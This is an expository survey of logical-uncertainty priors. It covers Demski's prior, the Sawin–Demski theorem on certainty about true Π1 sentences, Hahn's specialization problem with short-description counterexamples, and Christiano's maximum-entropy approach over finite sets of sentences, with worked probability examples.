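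The bound applies when the instances are the only evidence, but it can fail when there is other evidence. For example, one prior over bit sequences gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd-numbered ones are coin flips, and 1/2 to the reverse. If every bit revealed, starting with bit 1, is 0, then just before each even-numbered bit the first hypothesis has probability 1/3 and the next bit has a 2/3 chance of being 0. These probabilities never rise, even though "all even-numbered bits are 0" started at 1/2 and every instance revealed has been true. This is because each 0 at an odd place supports the second hypothesis as much as each 0 at an even place counts against it.

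Demski's prior would work for this particular sequence because his process can also draw the sentence "every bit is 0", which predicts all the evidence. But the example shows that a positive prior probability isn't always enough for learning.

### The doubt that remains

The probability of U given its first n instances is 2^(−20) divided by the joint probability of those instances. If the joint probability falls towards 2^(−18) as n grows, the conditional probability of U rises towards 1/4 but never exceeds it. The remaining 3/4 belongs to theories in which every instance S(0), S(1), S(2), … is true but U is false.

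Such theories can be consistent because a proof has finitely many lines and can use only finitely many instances. If "not U" contradicted the full set of instances, it would contradict some finite set of them, and that finite set would imply U. For most universal sentences, no finite set of instances implies U. Logicians call a theory ω-inconsistent (omega-inconsistent) if it proves every instance of some universal sentence and also proves that the universal sentence is false.

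The earlier example of the raven that counting never reaches had this form, but an induction axiom covering blackness would have ruled it out. Induction can't rule out the following sentence, where S is a predicate about which nothing else is known:

"PA is inconsistent, and S(x) holds exactly when x is smaller than the smallest code of a proof of 0 = 1."

PA proves of each particular number that neither it nor any smaller number codes such a proof. PA and the quoted sentence together therefore prove S(0), S(1) and so on. But S fails at the number that codes the proof, so U is false. The combination is consistent because PA can't refute its own inconsistency and the second half of the sentence only defines S. Demski's process can draw this sentence, so the prior always gives some probability to theories of this kind.

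The two descriptions of the prior are compatible, because Demski's disclaimer was about U and the later description fits the predictions about instances. In the example, the joint probability of the first n instances approaches 2^(−18), which is also the probability that every instance with a numeral holds. Given the first n instances, the probability that all the remaining ones hold therefore goes to 1 as n grows. The 3/4 probability that U is false then concerns only a counterexample that no numeral names.

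Someone who only bets on particular cases loses nothing by this. Whether the doubt about U is reasonable depends on the subject. If some ravens might have no names, it makes sense to allow for an unnamed white one. But every natural number has a numeral, so a claim about all natural numbers has no unnamed cases.

In arithmetic, checking instances of a universal statement doesn't raise its probability under the exact prior. PA proves that 100 is the sum of two primes, so that sentence has probability 1 from the start. Goldbach's conjecture therefore has a fixed probability relative to PA. The approximations converge to it, and checking more even numbers doesn't change that limit. If PA neither proves nor refutes the conjecture, the probability is below 1. As a rough illustration, suppose the conjecture has weight 2^(−20), its negation is two bits longer, and no other sentence affects either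 one. The process keeps whichever of the two it draws first, so the conjecture has probability 4/5. In the full prior, many other sentences imply one or the other, and nobody knows the true figure.

### What it costs to remove the doubt

The Gaifman condition removes the doubt by making a universal sentence exactly as probable as all its instances being true together. Mercier and colleagues note an empiricist defense of this: once every case in a sequence has been observed, nothing should remain uncertain. A critic might object that real experience is always finite, so rules about infinitely many cases are unnecessary. Hutter and colleagues answer that results about the limit are usually easier to get first and can guide the search for good finite priors.

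Any assignment that satisfies the Gaifman condition over PA gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1, as the prior of Hutter and colleagues illustrates. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences, and Mercier and colleagues use his theorem to show that no formula can define such an assignment. This is much worse than failing to be computable in the limit. A halting oracle is enough to compute anything that is computable in the limit, but computing such an assignment would take more than a halting oracle for machines that themselves have halting oracles, or any finite number of further steps of this kind.

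A natural compromise is to require certainty only about true Π1 sentences. Demski took up this idea in July 2013 at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI.

The consistency of any theory with a computable list of axioms is a Π1 sentence. A reasoner who gave every true Π1 sentence probability 1 would be certain that PA is consistent, although PA can't prove it. She could then add that claim to PA and be certain that the stronger theory is consistent too. Demski hoped that an AI system could go beyond its initial axioms this way.

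The second benefit is a kind of self-knowledge. Suppose a program's guesses for some sentence A converge to 0.7. Then the sentence "there is a stage after which every guess for A is above 0.6" is true. It is a Σ2 sentence, meaning it has the form "there is an x such that for all y, R(x,y)". It follows from a true Π1 sentence about a particular stage, such as stage 4,000, so the reasoner would be certain that her limiting probability for A is at least 0.6. The same argument gives upper bounds. An earlier MIRI workshop had proposed a similar property as a way for a reasoner to have accurate beliefs about her own probabilities.

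### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

Will Sawin, then at Princeton, proved at the workshop that the compromise has a serious drawback. He and Demski wrote up the result that month, and MIRI published it in December 2014. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, certainty in the limit about true Π1 sentences, together with some plausible coherence properties, forces arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some short true Π2 sentences.

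A short proof uses the self-knowledge just described. Suppose that P is coherent over PA, that a program's guesses converge to P, and that P gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1.

1. Every true Σ2 sentence has probability 1, because it follows from a true Π1 sentence about the particular x that makes it true. Every false Π2 sentence therefore has probability 0. For example, if there were no twin primes beyond 10^50, the Π1 sentence stating this would have probability 1 and the twin prime conjecture would have probability 0.
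2. Choose a small number, such as 1/1,000. Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "for every stage x there is a later stage y at which the guess for G is below 1/1,000". This is a Π2 sentence, since a program can compute the guess at any given stage.
3. Suppose G is false. By step 1 its probability is 0, so the guesses for G converge to 0 and are below 1/1,000 from some stage on. But that makes G true. So G can't be false.
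4. Since G is true, the guesses for it fall below 1/1,000 again and again without end. Their limit is therefore at most 1/1,000.

The same proof works for any other positive number in place of 1/1,000. The result also follows from a more general fact. No program can eventually settle on the right answer for every Π2 sentence, even if it is allowed to change its answer many times. If every true Π2 sentence had a probability of at least 1/100, a program could do this by checking whether its current estimate of the sentence's probability was above 1/200.

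The word "short" in the abstract matters because any assignment that spreads probability over infinitely many incompatible sentences must give some of them very little, and it can reasonably give little to long ones. But G is mostly a description of the program that makes the guesses, and replacing 1/1,000 with 2^(−1,000,000) makes it only slightly longer. Hahn requires any sentence that might be true to get a probability of at least 2^(−length). If G has 10,000 bits, that would be at least 2^(−10,000), but the theorem implies that G's probability is below 2^(−1,000,000).

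This defeats much of the purpose of using probabilities in mathematics. A reasoner who can't settle a sentence should be able to remain unsure of it, but here she becomes almost certain that a true sentence is false. Demski thought some of these errors might be tolerable, since any reasoner has trouble with sentences about her own probabilities, and G is such a sentence. The proof doesn't establish whether the same error would occur with familiar Π2 sentences such as the twin prime conjecture.

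### A stronger conclusion

No assignment can satisfy the assumptions in this proof. We can show this by turning the guesses for a sentence into a verdict. The verdict starts at "no", switches to "yes" whenever the guess rises above 3/4, and switches back to "no" whenever it falls below 1/4. Otherwise it stays the same. Since the guesses converge, the verdict changes only finitely many times.

Let H be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "from some stage on, the verdict on H is always 'no'". If the verdict settles on "no", then H is equivalent to a true Σ2 sentence and has probability 1, so the guesses rise above 3/4 and the verdict changes to "yes". If the verdict settles on "yes", some true Π1 sentence states that it is "yes" at every stage after a certain point. That sentence has probability 1 and contradicts H, so H has probability 0 and the verdict changes to "no". Both cases are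 impossible. This is the earlier inseparability argument, with programs that settle on an answer replacing programs that halt.

So no coherent assignment over PA that is computable in the limit gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. One possible response is to let the guesses for some sentences fluctuate forever. If the guesses still go to 1 for true Σ2 sentences and to 0 for false Π2 sentences, the argument about G still applies, and the guesses for G, which is true, fall below any chosen bound infinitely often.

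Another possibility is to weaken coherence. The betting argument for coherence assumes that every bet is eventually settled, but a bet on the twin prime conjecture may never be. Suppose a reasoner values a ticket on the conjecture at 0.3 and a ticket on its negation at 0.3. A bookmaker who buys both from her for 0.6 gains 0.4 if the conjecture is ever settled but loses his 0.6 if it isn't, so he can't count on a profit. If probabilities allow for bets that are never settled, P(A) + P(not A) need not equal 1.

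Marcello Herreshoff suggested an extreme version at the workshop, in which the random process draws only Π1 sentences. If it starts from PA, it rejects every false Π1 sentence, since PA refutes it, and eventually accepts every true one. The finished theory is therefore always PA plus all the true Π1 sentences. A sentence has probability 1 if this theory proves it and 0 if not. For some sentences, the theory proves neither the sentence nor its negation, so both have probability 0. This assignment gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1, but it has no intermediate probabilities. The argument about H still applies, since it uses only features that this assignment has, so no program's guesses can converge to the assignment's values on every sentence.

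### Where the two 2012 priors stand

Demski's prior is coherent and computable in the limit, but it gives true Π1 sentences that PA can't prove, such as the consistency of PA, a probability that stays below 1 however long it is computed. In exchange, the prior never gives a true sentence of arithmetic probability 0. Every true sentence, including sentences such as G, is consistent with PA, so its probability is at least its own length weight.

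The prior of Hutter and colleagues, by contrast, avoids the errors in the theorem because no program approximates it, but it leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic. According to Demski, Hutter accepts this limitation. On that view, the prior describes how well a reasoner could learn about the world if her mathematical beliefs were always correct. That is a coherent ideal for learning about ravens, but it doesn't help someone decide how confident to be in Goldbach's conjecture.

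Hutter and colleagues drew on a 1982 paper by Gaifman and Marc Snir. After the workshop, some readers wondered whether Theorem 3.7 of that paper already contained Sawin's result. Alex Mennen looked into it and thought it probably did not. Another reader agreed, but had not worked through the whole paper.

There is good reason to think they were right. Gaifman and Snir start with a language for arithmetic and add symbols for empirical matters, such as the colour of the nth raven. Every interpretation they allow has the ordinary natural numbers as its objects, so all their assignments give every truth of arithmetic probability 1. By Tarski's theorem, none of these assignments is definable over the full language. Sawin's theorem concerns assignments that a program can approximate, and none of Gaifman and Snir's assignments is of that kind.

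Gaifman and Snir do speak of definable probabilities, but they apply the term to an assignment's values on a restricted set of sentences. The set contains claims such as "raven 7 is black" and their combinations using "and", "or" and "not". The values on this set determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that the restriction removes the reason for including arithmetic, since the only arithmetical symbols left in these sentences are the numerals. They also consider covering arithmetical sentences only up to a fixed number of alternating quantifiers. Definable priors exist in that case, but a computable one could cover only sentences whose quantifiers all have explicit upper limits, such as "for every x below 1,000". That would exclude Goldbach's conjecture and the consistency of PA.

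## December 2013: The specialization problem

In an online discussion of MIRI's December 2013 workshop, Jeremy Hahn, a graduate student in mathematics at Harvard, distinguished "generalization" from "specialization". Suppose someone checks a million sentences of the same form and finds that 90% of them are true. Generalization is the step from this result to the conclusion that about 90% of the unchecked sentences are true as well. Specialization is the step from that general rate to a probability of 0.9 for a particular unchecked sentence. Much of the exchange is in *All of JeremyHahn's Comments + Replies*, a page on the forum LessWrong.

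Hahn thought that most existing proposals, including Demski's, could already generalize. Specialization is easier than generalization when the rule is universal. If φ(x) holds for every odd x, then φ(994543) follows logically. But a reasoner who knows only that φ(x) holds for 90% of the numbers below 10 million can't deduce whether φ(994543) is true. At the workshop, Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, pointed out that Demski's prior can give φ(994543) a probability far from 0.9 in this case.

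### What the workshop wanted from a prior

The note that Hahn wrote up for the workshop concerns a mathematician with a finite memory, who considers only a finite set S of sentences and, as in Gaifman's second proposal, has to be consistent only within that set. The participants settled on four properties that her prior should have, besides coherence:

1. A program can compute the prior from S, and can quickly approximate the result of conditioning on a new axiom.
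2. As S grows to take in the whole language, the probabilities approach a coherent limit, and the limit is the same whatever order the sentences arrive in.
3. Any sentence that coherence doesn't force to 0 has a probability of at least 2^(−length).
4. If the reasoner conditions on a statistical statement, such as "90% of φ(0), φ(1), ..., φ(N) are true", then each particular φ(c) gets a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence demands otherwise.

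Hahn judged Demski's prior the closest to satisfactory. In his view it clearly has a stable limit and gives every possible sentence enough probability, though computing it quickly seems difficult. Most of the discussion was about the requirement on statistical statements, which he called subtle and hard to formalize.

One difficulty is that a sentence can belong to several sequences. Suppose φ holds for 90% of the 10 million numbers below 10 million, but for only 20% of the million that end in 3. The number 994543 is in both groups, so the fourth property seems to require both 0.9 and 0.2. Here the narrower group's rate should apply, and the numbers that don't end in 3 should get about 0.98, since 8.8 million of those 9 million satisfy φ. But if 20% were instead the rate among a group that only partly overlaps the range, it would be much less clear which probability to assign. Philosophers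 call this the reference class problem. Christiano's objection doesn't depend on it, because Demski's prior goes wrong even with only one sequence and one rate.

### A number with a short description

Let φ be a predicate about which the reasoner knows nothing, so that φ(1), φ(2) and so on are logically independent. Assume that each sentence has the same length weight as its negation. Demski's process is then equally likely to draw φ(n) or "not φ(n)" first, and each φ(n) has probability 1/2.

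Suppose the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the sentences φ(1), ..., φ(10^100) are true, so exactly 10^99 are false. According to Hahn, the process will still settle the sentences it meets first by fair coin flips, since neither answer contradicts the statistical statement. After about 2·10^99 flips, it will have made 10^99 sentences false and must declare the remaining 8·10^99 true. The overall rate is still 90%, because half of the first 2·10^99 sentences and all of the remaining 8·10^99 are true.

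If the process reached the sentences in a uniformly random order, each would have a one in five chance of being among the first 2·10^99. Its probability would be 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 0.9. But the process tends to reach short sentences first, so φ(1) keeps a probability of about 0.5 even after the reasoner learns the 90% rate.

The same applies to large numbers that happen to have short descriptions. Hahn's example is the number

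c = ⌊7^(7^(7^7)) × π⌋ mod 10^100,

which is what remains of the last 100 digits after one multiplies π by an enormous power of 7 and rounds down. Nothing connects this number to φ, and a direct calculation of its digits is hopeless. Yet the formula for it is short. Suppose the sentence φ(c), written with this formula, takes 200 bits. After 2^210 draws, the chance that the process has drawn neither φ(c) nor its negation is below 1 in 10^400. But 2^210 is only about 1.6·10^63, so the process can't have come anywhere near its limit of 10^99 false sentences. It therefore settles φ(c) with a fair coin.

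Numbers like c are rare. Fewer than 2^300 numbers have a description shorter than 300 bits, which is at most about one in 5 billion of the numbers up to 10^100. Most of the others need about 332 bits, so the prior can give most sentences roughly the right probability and still be wrong about almost every sentence that can be written briefly.

Even ordinary decimal numerals produce a milder version of the problem. If the process settled the sentences strictly in order of the number of digits, the numbers with at most 99 digits, which make up a tenth of the range, would all get probability 0.5. That would use up about half of the permitted exceptions. The other half would be spread over the 100-digit numbers, which would each get a probability of about 0.944.

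Hahn describes the prior as extremely confident that short statements are counterexamples to broad statistical trends. This is too strong for a single sentence, since a probability of 0.5 expresses no confidence either way, but it is accurate for large groups. Among 1,000 unrelated sentences with short descriptions, the expected number of exceptions is about 500 under the prior and 100 under the general rate, and the prior gives almost no probability to a count as low as 100. If the short sentences follow the general rate, a reasoner who sells 1,000 tickets on them at 0.5 each takes in 500 and pays out about 900.

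### Ten sentences and a hundred sentences

A set of ten sentences, exactly nine of them true, shows the effect. The process settles them from shortest to longest, flipping a fair coin for each until one comes out false. The rest must then be true. For k up to 9, the kth sentence is false with probability 2^(−k), because the first k − 1 coins must come out "true" and the kth "false". If the first nine sentences all come out true, the tenth must be false.

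| Place in order of length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being true | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.969 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Coherence requires the ten probabilities to add up to 9, the expected number of true sentences, so their average is exactly 0.9. The individual probabilities can take any values from 0 to 1 that have this sum.

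With a hundred sentences and exactly ten exceptions, the first ten sentences each have a probability of exactly 0.5, because the process can't run out of exceptions before the eleventh. The 20th has a probability of 0.75 and the 30th about 0.985. The rise from 0.5 to nearly 1 happens around the 20th sentence, and it becomes sharper as the set grows. For 10^100 sentences, it happens around sentence 2·10^99, give or take roughly 10^50, which is a negligible fraction of the range.

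The size of the distortion depends on the fraction of sentences that are true. If a fraction f is false, where f is at most 1/2, then roughly the shortest 2f of the sentences get 0.5 and the rest get nearly 1. When 50% are true, every sentence gets 0.5 and length makes no difference. When 99% are true, the shortest 2% get 0.5. As the trend becomes more reliable, fewer sentences get 0.5, but that value is further from the correct probability.

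### Whether proper conditioning removes the problem

One reader objected that the note doesn't describe conditioning. In the note's account, the process already has the 90% statement when it makes its first draw. That amounts to adding the statement as an axiom, which can give a different answer from conditioning on it, as the toy case with p and q showed.

The reader used three independent sentences, a, b and c, and the evidence that exactly one of them is true. Before the evidence, each of the eight possible combinations of truth values has probability 1/8. Conditioning discards the five combinations that don't fit and leaves three with probability 1/3 each, so a, b and c each get 1/3. The method in the note instead starts by assigning probability 1/2 to a. It then splits the remaining 1/2, for the case where a is false, equally between b and c, so they get 1/4 each. According to the reader,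 the note uses the probability of a before the evidence where it should use the probability of a given the evidence. Conditioning with 10^100 independent fair sentences gives each of them a probability of exactly 0.9.

Hahn granted that he had written the note in a hurry and that something might be wrong with it. But he replied that the statistical statement is itself a sentence of the language, so the process has to settle it too, and may do so before it settles the others. Let E be the statement "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and suppose the process settles a, then E, then b, then c.

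E is possible whichever value a gets, so a separate fair coin decides E. In 1/4 of all runs, E and a are both true, so b and c must be false. In another 1/4, E is true and a is false, so b or c must be true, each in 1/8 of all runs. We can now condition on E properly by keeping only the runs in which it is true.

| Order of settling | P(E) | a given E | b given E | c given E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
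| a, b, c, E | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a, E, b, c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The reader's calculation is correct for the order in which E comes last, when the other sentences have already determined it. Hahn's order gives unequal values even though nobody has confused conditioning with adding an axiom. (His comment assigns the larger length weights to b and c. This looks like a slip, since sentences with larger weights tend to come up earlier, and his order requires a and E to come first.)

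In the original example, the 90% statement is short compared with almost all of its instances, so the process usually reaches it early. If it came last, it would be true only if 10^100 fair coins landed exactly 90% one way, which has a probability of about 2^(−5.3·10^99). So in almost every run where the statement is true, the process drew it before most of its instances. Conditioning on the statement selects those runs, in which the process settles the short instances by fair coin flips.

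The ten-sentence case shows how strong this selection is. Suppose the statement "exactly nine are true" comes first in half of all runs and last in the other half. When it comes first, it is true half the time, and in those runs the shortest sentence has probability 0.5. When it comes last, it is true in only 10 out of 1,024 cases, and in those the shortest sentence has probability 0.9. The statement came first in about 98% of the runs where it is true, so the shortest sentence ends up with a probability of about 0.51.

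The reader's objection is therefore correct about the note's wording, but it doesn't refute Christiano's point. It assumes a prior under which the instances are independent coin flips, and a reasoner with such a prior can't learn from instances, as the raven example showed. Such a prior also violates the third property on Hahn's list, because it gives the 90% statement far less probability than 2^(−length). Demski's prior can learn statistical statements because it draws them directly, but this also causes the trouble with short sentences.

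### Simple rules

Demski found Hahn's answer clarifying but wasn't sure how much it should worry him. He argued that the note estimates φ(n) from a narrow part of the prior. The full language also contains simple rules, such as "φ(n) holds exactly when n is not divisible by 10". This rule implies the 90% statement, so learning the statement makes the rule more probable. He expected the rule to be much more probable than theories that assign truth values at random to 10^99 simple cases, because those theories are very complex. He thought learning the rate up to some limit L would likely also raise the probability of the next case, φ(L + 1).

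Rules of this kind can give the right probability to individual sentences. For each digit from 0 to 9, one rule makes φ(n) true exactly when n doesn't end in that digit. Each of these ten rules makes exactly 90% of the sentences up to 10^100 true. For any given c, nine of the ten rules make φ(c) true, so if the rules are equally likely, φ(c) gets probability 0.9 however short c's description is.

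The result depends on how much of the total probability such rules receive. Any one random-looking assignment of truth values is far less probable than a short rule, but these assignments vastly outnumber short rules and together may still have most of the probability. Since a rule R of this kind implies the 90% statement, conditioning on the statement divides R's probability by the statement's prior probability. The increase is large only if the statement was improbable to begin with.

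For example, suppose the ten rules have a combined prior probability of 1%, and that without a rule the process accepts the 90% statement half the time. After the reasoner learns the statement, the rules have a combined probability of about 2%, and φ(c) gets 0.51. If instead the process accepts the statement without a rule only once in a thousand runs, perhaps because it has usually accepted some other rate by then, the rules' combined probability rises to about 91% and φ(c) gets 0.86.

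Nobody in the discussion worked out which of these is closer to the full prior. A rule has to come up early, because otherwise coin flips on short instances will probably contradict it. After 20 such flips, only about one run in a million still agrees with any particular rule. Demski's reply shows that the note's value of 0.5 doesn't follow for the full prior, since the note leaves out every theory that contains a rule, but it doesn't show that the true value is near 0.9.

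Another participant, who posted as Manfred, argued that some preference for numbers with short descriptions is reasonable. Suppose φ holds for just one number in the range, and the reasoner has learned that this number has a description of less than 100 bits. She should then think the number is more likely to be one with a short description than an arbitrary one with 100 digits. This is a good argument when something simple picks out the exceptions. It doesn't support Demski's prior in these runs, where short sentences are often exceptions only because the process flipped coins for them before it used up its quota.

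### A sequence with no pattern

Hahn answered Demski with a sequence of statements that fit no simple rule, each independently true with probability 90%. They might describe random outputs from some device, or be mathematical statements too complicated for anyone to find a pattern in. After seeing many of them, a reasoner should be confident that about 90% of the next 10^100 are true. Hahn asked whether each of the next 10^100 would then get probability 0.9, or whether the ones with simple descriptions would get something closer to 0.5.

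One of Demski's two replies was that his prior doesn't differ too much from priors over programs, so it can't do too badly where they do well. His 2012 paper had only conjectured such a close relation, and even with exponential dominance, his prior could need several times as much evidence as they do.

His other reply was that the prior includes partial theories, which imply a rate without predicting each case. Suppose nothing else is known about the predicates F and G. The sentence "for every x, φ(x) holds exactly when F(x) or G(x) does" makes φ(x) false only when both F(x) and G(x) are false. If each is a fair coin flip, φ(x) has probability 3/4. More complicated combinations come closer to the observed rate. For instance, if φ(x) holds exactly when F(x), G(x) or H(x) does, or when both J(x) and K(x) do, the probability is 29/32, or about 0.906.

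These partial theories are a better answer to Hahn than "not divisible by 10", because they need no pattern in the data and impose no quota of exceptions that short sentences could use up. However, Demski's process won't reproduce the rates exactly, since it can draw φ(x) itself before it draws anything about F or G. Suppose it has accepted the rule with F and G and is equally likely to draw φ(x), F(x), G(x) or any of their negations. Drawing φ(x), F(x) or G(x) makes φ(x) true, and drawing "not φ(x)" makes it false. Drawing "not F(x)" or "not G(x)" leaves its probability at 1/2. The probability of φ(x) is therefore (3 + 0 + 2 × 1/2)/6, which is 2/3 rather than 3/4. If the sentences about F and G are longer than those about φ, the probability is even closer to 1/2.

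Demski conceded that his prior might still give the simpler statements a probability closer to 50%. Hahn's question remains open for a reasoner who has watched the sequence for a long time, because nobody calculated how much probability the partial theories would have by then.

Later work returned to such sequences, using bits from a biased coin. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that a successor to the 2012 prior fails to learn the coin's bias, and suggests that the original prior would too. *Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision* withdraws the argument as stated, because the argument works when the reasoner adds each observation as an axiom but not when she conditions on it. The reader who objected to Hahn's note had relied on the same distinction.

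### Other ways of drawing sentences

Hahn's note lists several possible repairs, none of them fully worked out. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent prior that maximizes a quantity similar to entropy, an idea he developed further in 2014. Other suggestions would change how the process draws sentences or what kind of statistical evidence the reasoner uses.

A reader suggested drawing sentences uniformly from S, regardless of length. If S is finite and contains all the instances of φ, this solves the problem, because the process treats the instances alike and gives each the average probability of 0.9. But a reasoner with a realistic memory can't hold 10^100 instances. If S contains only 1,000 of them, the process can flip a coin for each without coming near the limit of 10^99 exceptions, so each gets probability 0.5.

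Another commenter objected that drawing sentences uniformly doesn't favor simpler theories, and that this largely defeats the purpose of such a prior. The reader replied that the preference for short sentences seemed to him just a way to make infinite sums finite. He argued that a reasoner with a finite S doesn't need it and could learn from experience whether simple theories tend to be true.

The problem with this reply is that the reasoner might not be able to learn that a universal sentence is true. Suppose S contains N instances of φ, their negations, the sentence "every φ(x) is true", and its negation. If sentences are drawn uniformly, the process accepts the universal sentence only if it draws it before any sentence that contradicts it. About half of the other sentences do, so the chance is about 1/N, which goes to 0 as S grows. The universal sentence's probability would eventually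 fall below the 2^(−length) that Hahn asks for, and no fixed amount of evidence could make the sentence probable for every size of S. Length weights prevent this by keeping the universal sentence's share of the draws fixed as the number of instances grows.

The reader who had objected to Hahn's account of conditioning suggested a prior that assigns equal probability to every consistent way of making the sentences in S true or false, without successive draws. Manfred similarly proposed picking an assignment at random and discarding it if it disagrees with the evidence. Hahn asked what would happen as S grows, and a workshop participant answered that the probabilities depend heavily on the choice of S and don't converge.

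For example, if S contains only p and its negation, p has probability 1/2. Suppose S gains ten sentences of the form "p and r1", "p and r2" and so on, together with their negations, but not r1 to r10 themselves. If p is false, all ten are false, which gives a single assignment. If p is true, each of the ten can be true or false, which gives 1,024 assignments. The probability of p is then 1,024/1,025. Adding r1 to r10 brings it back to 1/2, because the truth values of p and r1 to r10 determine those of the conjunctions. Starting with conjunctions that contain "not p" would have pushed the probability of p towards 0 instead. Alternating such additions can make the probability of p swing forever, so this method fails the requirement of a stable limit.

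The workshop had also considered a mixture, in which the process draws sentences until a random point, then chooses among all the remaining consistent assignments at once. If the process has accepted the 90% statement before it switches, the instances it hasn't reached get a probability of about 0.9, but those it has already settled still depend on coin flips. The participant added that the reasoner should learn the 90% statement by ordinary conditioning, without a special procedure for statistical evidence.

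Hahn thought the most promising idea was to change the statistical statement. The reasoner would condition on "a random φ(i), chosen according to μ, is true with probability 90%" instead of "90% of the φ(i) are true". This counts short sentences more heavily, so the process can't as easily make them the exceptions.

For example, suppose a sequence has ten short sentences with 5% of the total weight each, and 1,000 long ones with 0.05% each. If 90% of the sentences are true, counting each equally, then 101 are false, and all ten short ones could be among them. A process that settles the short ones first gives each a probability of 0.5. If instead the true sentences have 90% of the weight, at most two of the short ones can be false. The same process then gives each short sentence about 0.80 and each long one nearly 1. The probabilities of the short sentences are still too low, but the error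 is a quarter of what it was.

The obstacle Hahn mentions is that the language cannot express statements about μ. He thought one could add symbols for it, along with new coherence conditions that give them meaning. It is also unclear where the weighted evidence would come from. A count over a range of numbers gives an ordinary percentage, which could hold even if every short sentence were an exception. To turn it into a weighted percentage, the reasoner would need to assume that short sentences follow the general trend, which is what the original problem was about.

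The last idea in the note uses compression. Unless the sentences are independent fair coin flips, their truth values can be encoded in a second list of sentences with a shorter total length. In the ten-sentence case, giving each truth value separately takes ten bits, but identifying the exception takes only about 3.3. If the process chose the whole pattern at once, it would pick among ten patterns of equal length, and each sentence would be true in nine of them, so each would get probability 0.9. Hahn hoped that drawing groups of sentences together, or weighting sentences by how much they express as well as by their length, might remove the problem without any special treatment of statistics.

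He considered this less promising than putting μ into the language. A single instance is shorter than a sentence describing a whole pattern, so under the existing rules the process usually settles many instances before it draws any pattern. If 90% of 10^100 sentences are true, even the most compact description of a typical pattern takes about 4.7·10^99 bits, so its weight is negligible. The process would need a rule for deciding in advance which sentences to draw together, but a sentence such as φ(994543) belongs to many groups at once.

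## 2014: Repairs by entropy and by limiting the set of sentences

Hahn's note describes in a single line the entropy-like quantity that Christiano suggested at the workshop. In June 2014, Christiano followed this suggestion with a full report, *Non-omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*. According to the abstract published by MIRI, it offers a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updating them after observations. Christiano says the main difficulty is relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner, while still letting her draw useful inferences and update correctly.

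The new approach works with probabilities directly, whereas Demski's process builds complete theories and averages over them. The reasoner keeps a finite set S of sentences, as in Gaifman's 2004 proposal, and requires coherence only for logical relations that she can prove inside S. Among the probability assignments that meet this requirement, she chooses the one with the most entropy.

### Coherence inside a finite set

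Hahn states the requirement for a set S that contains an always-true sentence, written ⊤, and the negation of each of its members. It has three parts:

1. P(⊤) = 1.
2. If φ, "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" are all in S, then P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
3. If φ and ψ are equivalent, and someone can write out the proof using only sentences in S, then P(φ) = P(ψ).

A program can find every relation of this kind by applying the rules of logic within S until they yield nothing new. This gives a list of linear equations with one unknown per sentence. 300 sentences therefore give 300 unknowns, whereas there are about 2·10^90 ways to assign true or false to 300 sentences.

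These conditions allow a kind of learning that full coherence rules out. Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 1/10 to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time displays a 7. If the calculator's errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, the reasoner's probability rises to 0.099/(0.099 + 0.001), or 99%. In his abstract, Christiano treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so an observation can be evidence about a mathematical fact.

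The drawback is that the reasoner can contradict herself in ways S is too small to expose. Let S contain a, b, c and all two-way combinations such as "a and not b", but no three-way ones, and suppose she learns that no two of a, b and c are both true. Then at most one is true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1. But this limit depends on all three sentences together, and the conditions only compare two at a time. If each combination has a quarter of the weight of a single sentence, maximizing the weighted entropy described below gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.393 each. A bookmaker can then sell her three tickets, each paying 1 if its sentence is true, for a total of 1.18, though at most one will pay out.

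### The entropy formula

The entropy of a probability assignment measures how uncommitted it is. A sentence with probability p contributes −p log p, and its negation contributes −(1 − p) log(1 − p). The sum of the two is largest at p = 1/2 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Christiano's "naive implementation", as Hahn calls it, multiplies each sentence's contribution by its length weight μ, and selects the coherent P that maximizes the total:

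−Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ), summed over all φ in S.

Hahn prints the formula without the minus sign. Taken literally, that version would push every sentence's probability as close to 0 or 1 as coherence allows, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

Even with the sign restored, the answer depends on which sentences are in S. If S contains only ⊤, p and their negations, no condition links p to "not p". Each then gets the probability that maximizes −P log P, which is 1/e, or about 0.37. Adding "⊤ and p", "⊤ and not p" and the sentences needed to prove the obvious equivalences forces the two probabilities to sum to 1. Both then rise to 1/2 if a sentence and its negation have equal weight, as they do in Hahn's examples.

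Adding sentences to S can change the probability of p again. If S gains "p and r" and "p and not r", each with the same weight as p, the probability of p rises to 2/3, because the entropy of each new sentence is highest at probability 1/2 and their probabilities must sum to that of p. If each has a quarter of p's weight, the probability of p rises only to 0.56. A reasoner could therefore change her opinion of p just by thinking about a few longer sentences that contain it.

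The length weights limit this as S grows. Each new sentence can only add conditions, and the total weight of the missing sentences shrinks towards 0, so the best assignment for S approaches the best coherent assignment for the whole language. There is only one best coherent assignment, because a mixture of two different assignments always has greater entropy than the average of their entropies. So the limit doesn't depend on the order in which sentences join S, as long as every sentence eventually joins. Counting all consistent truth assignments equally, as two participants in the online discussion had suggested, doesn't guarantee this.

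Every sentence that coherence doesn't rule out also keeps a positive probability in the limit. The slope of −P log P is infinite at 0, so raising a sentence's probability slightly above 0 always gains more entropy than it loses elsewhere. This guarantee is weaker than the lower bound of 2^(−length) that the workshop participants wanted.

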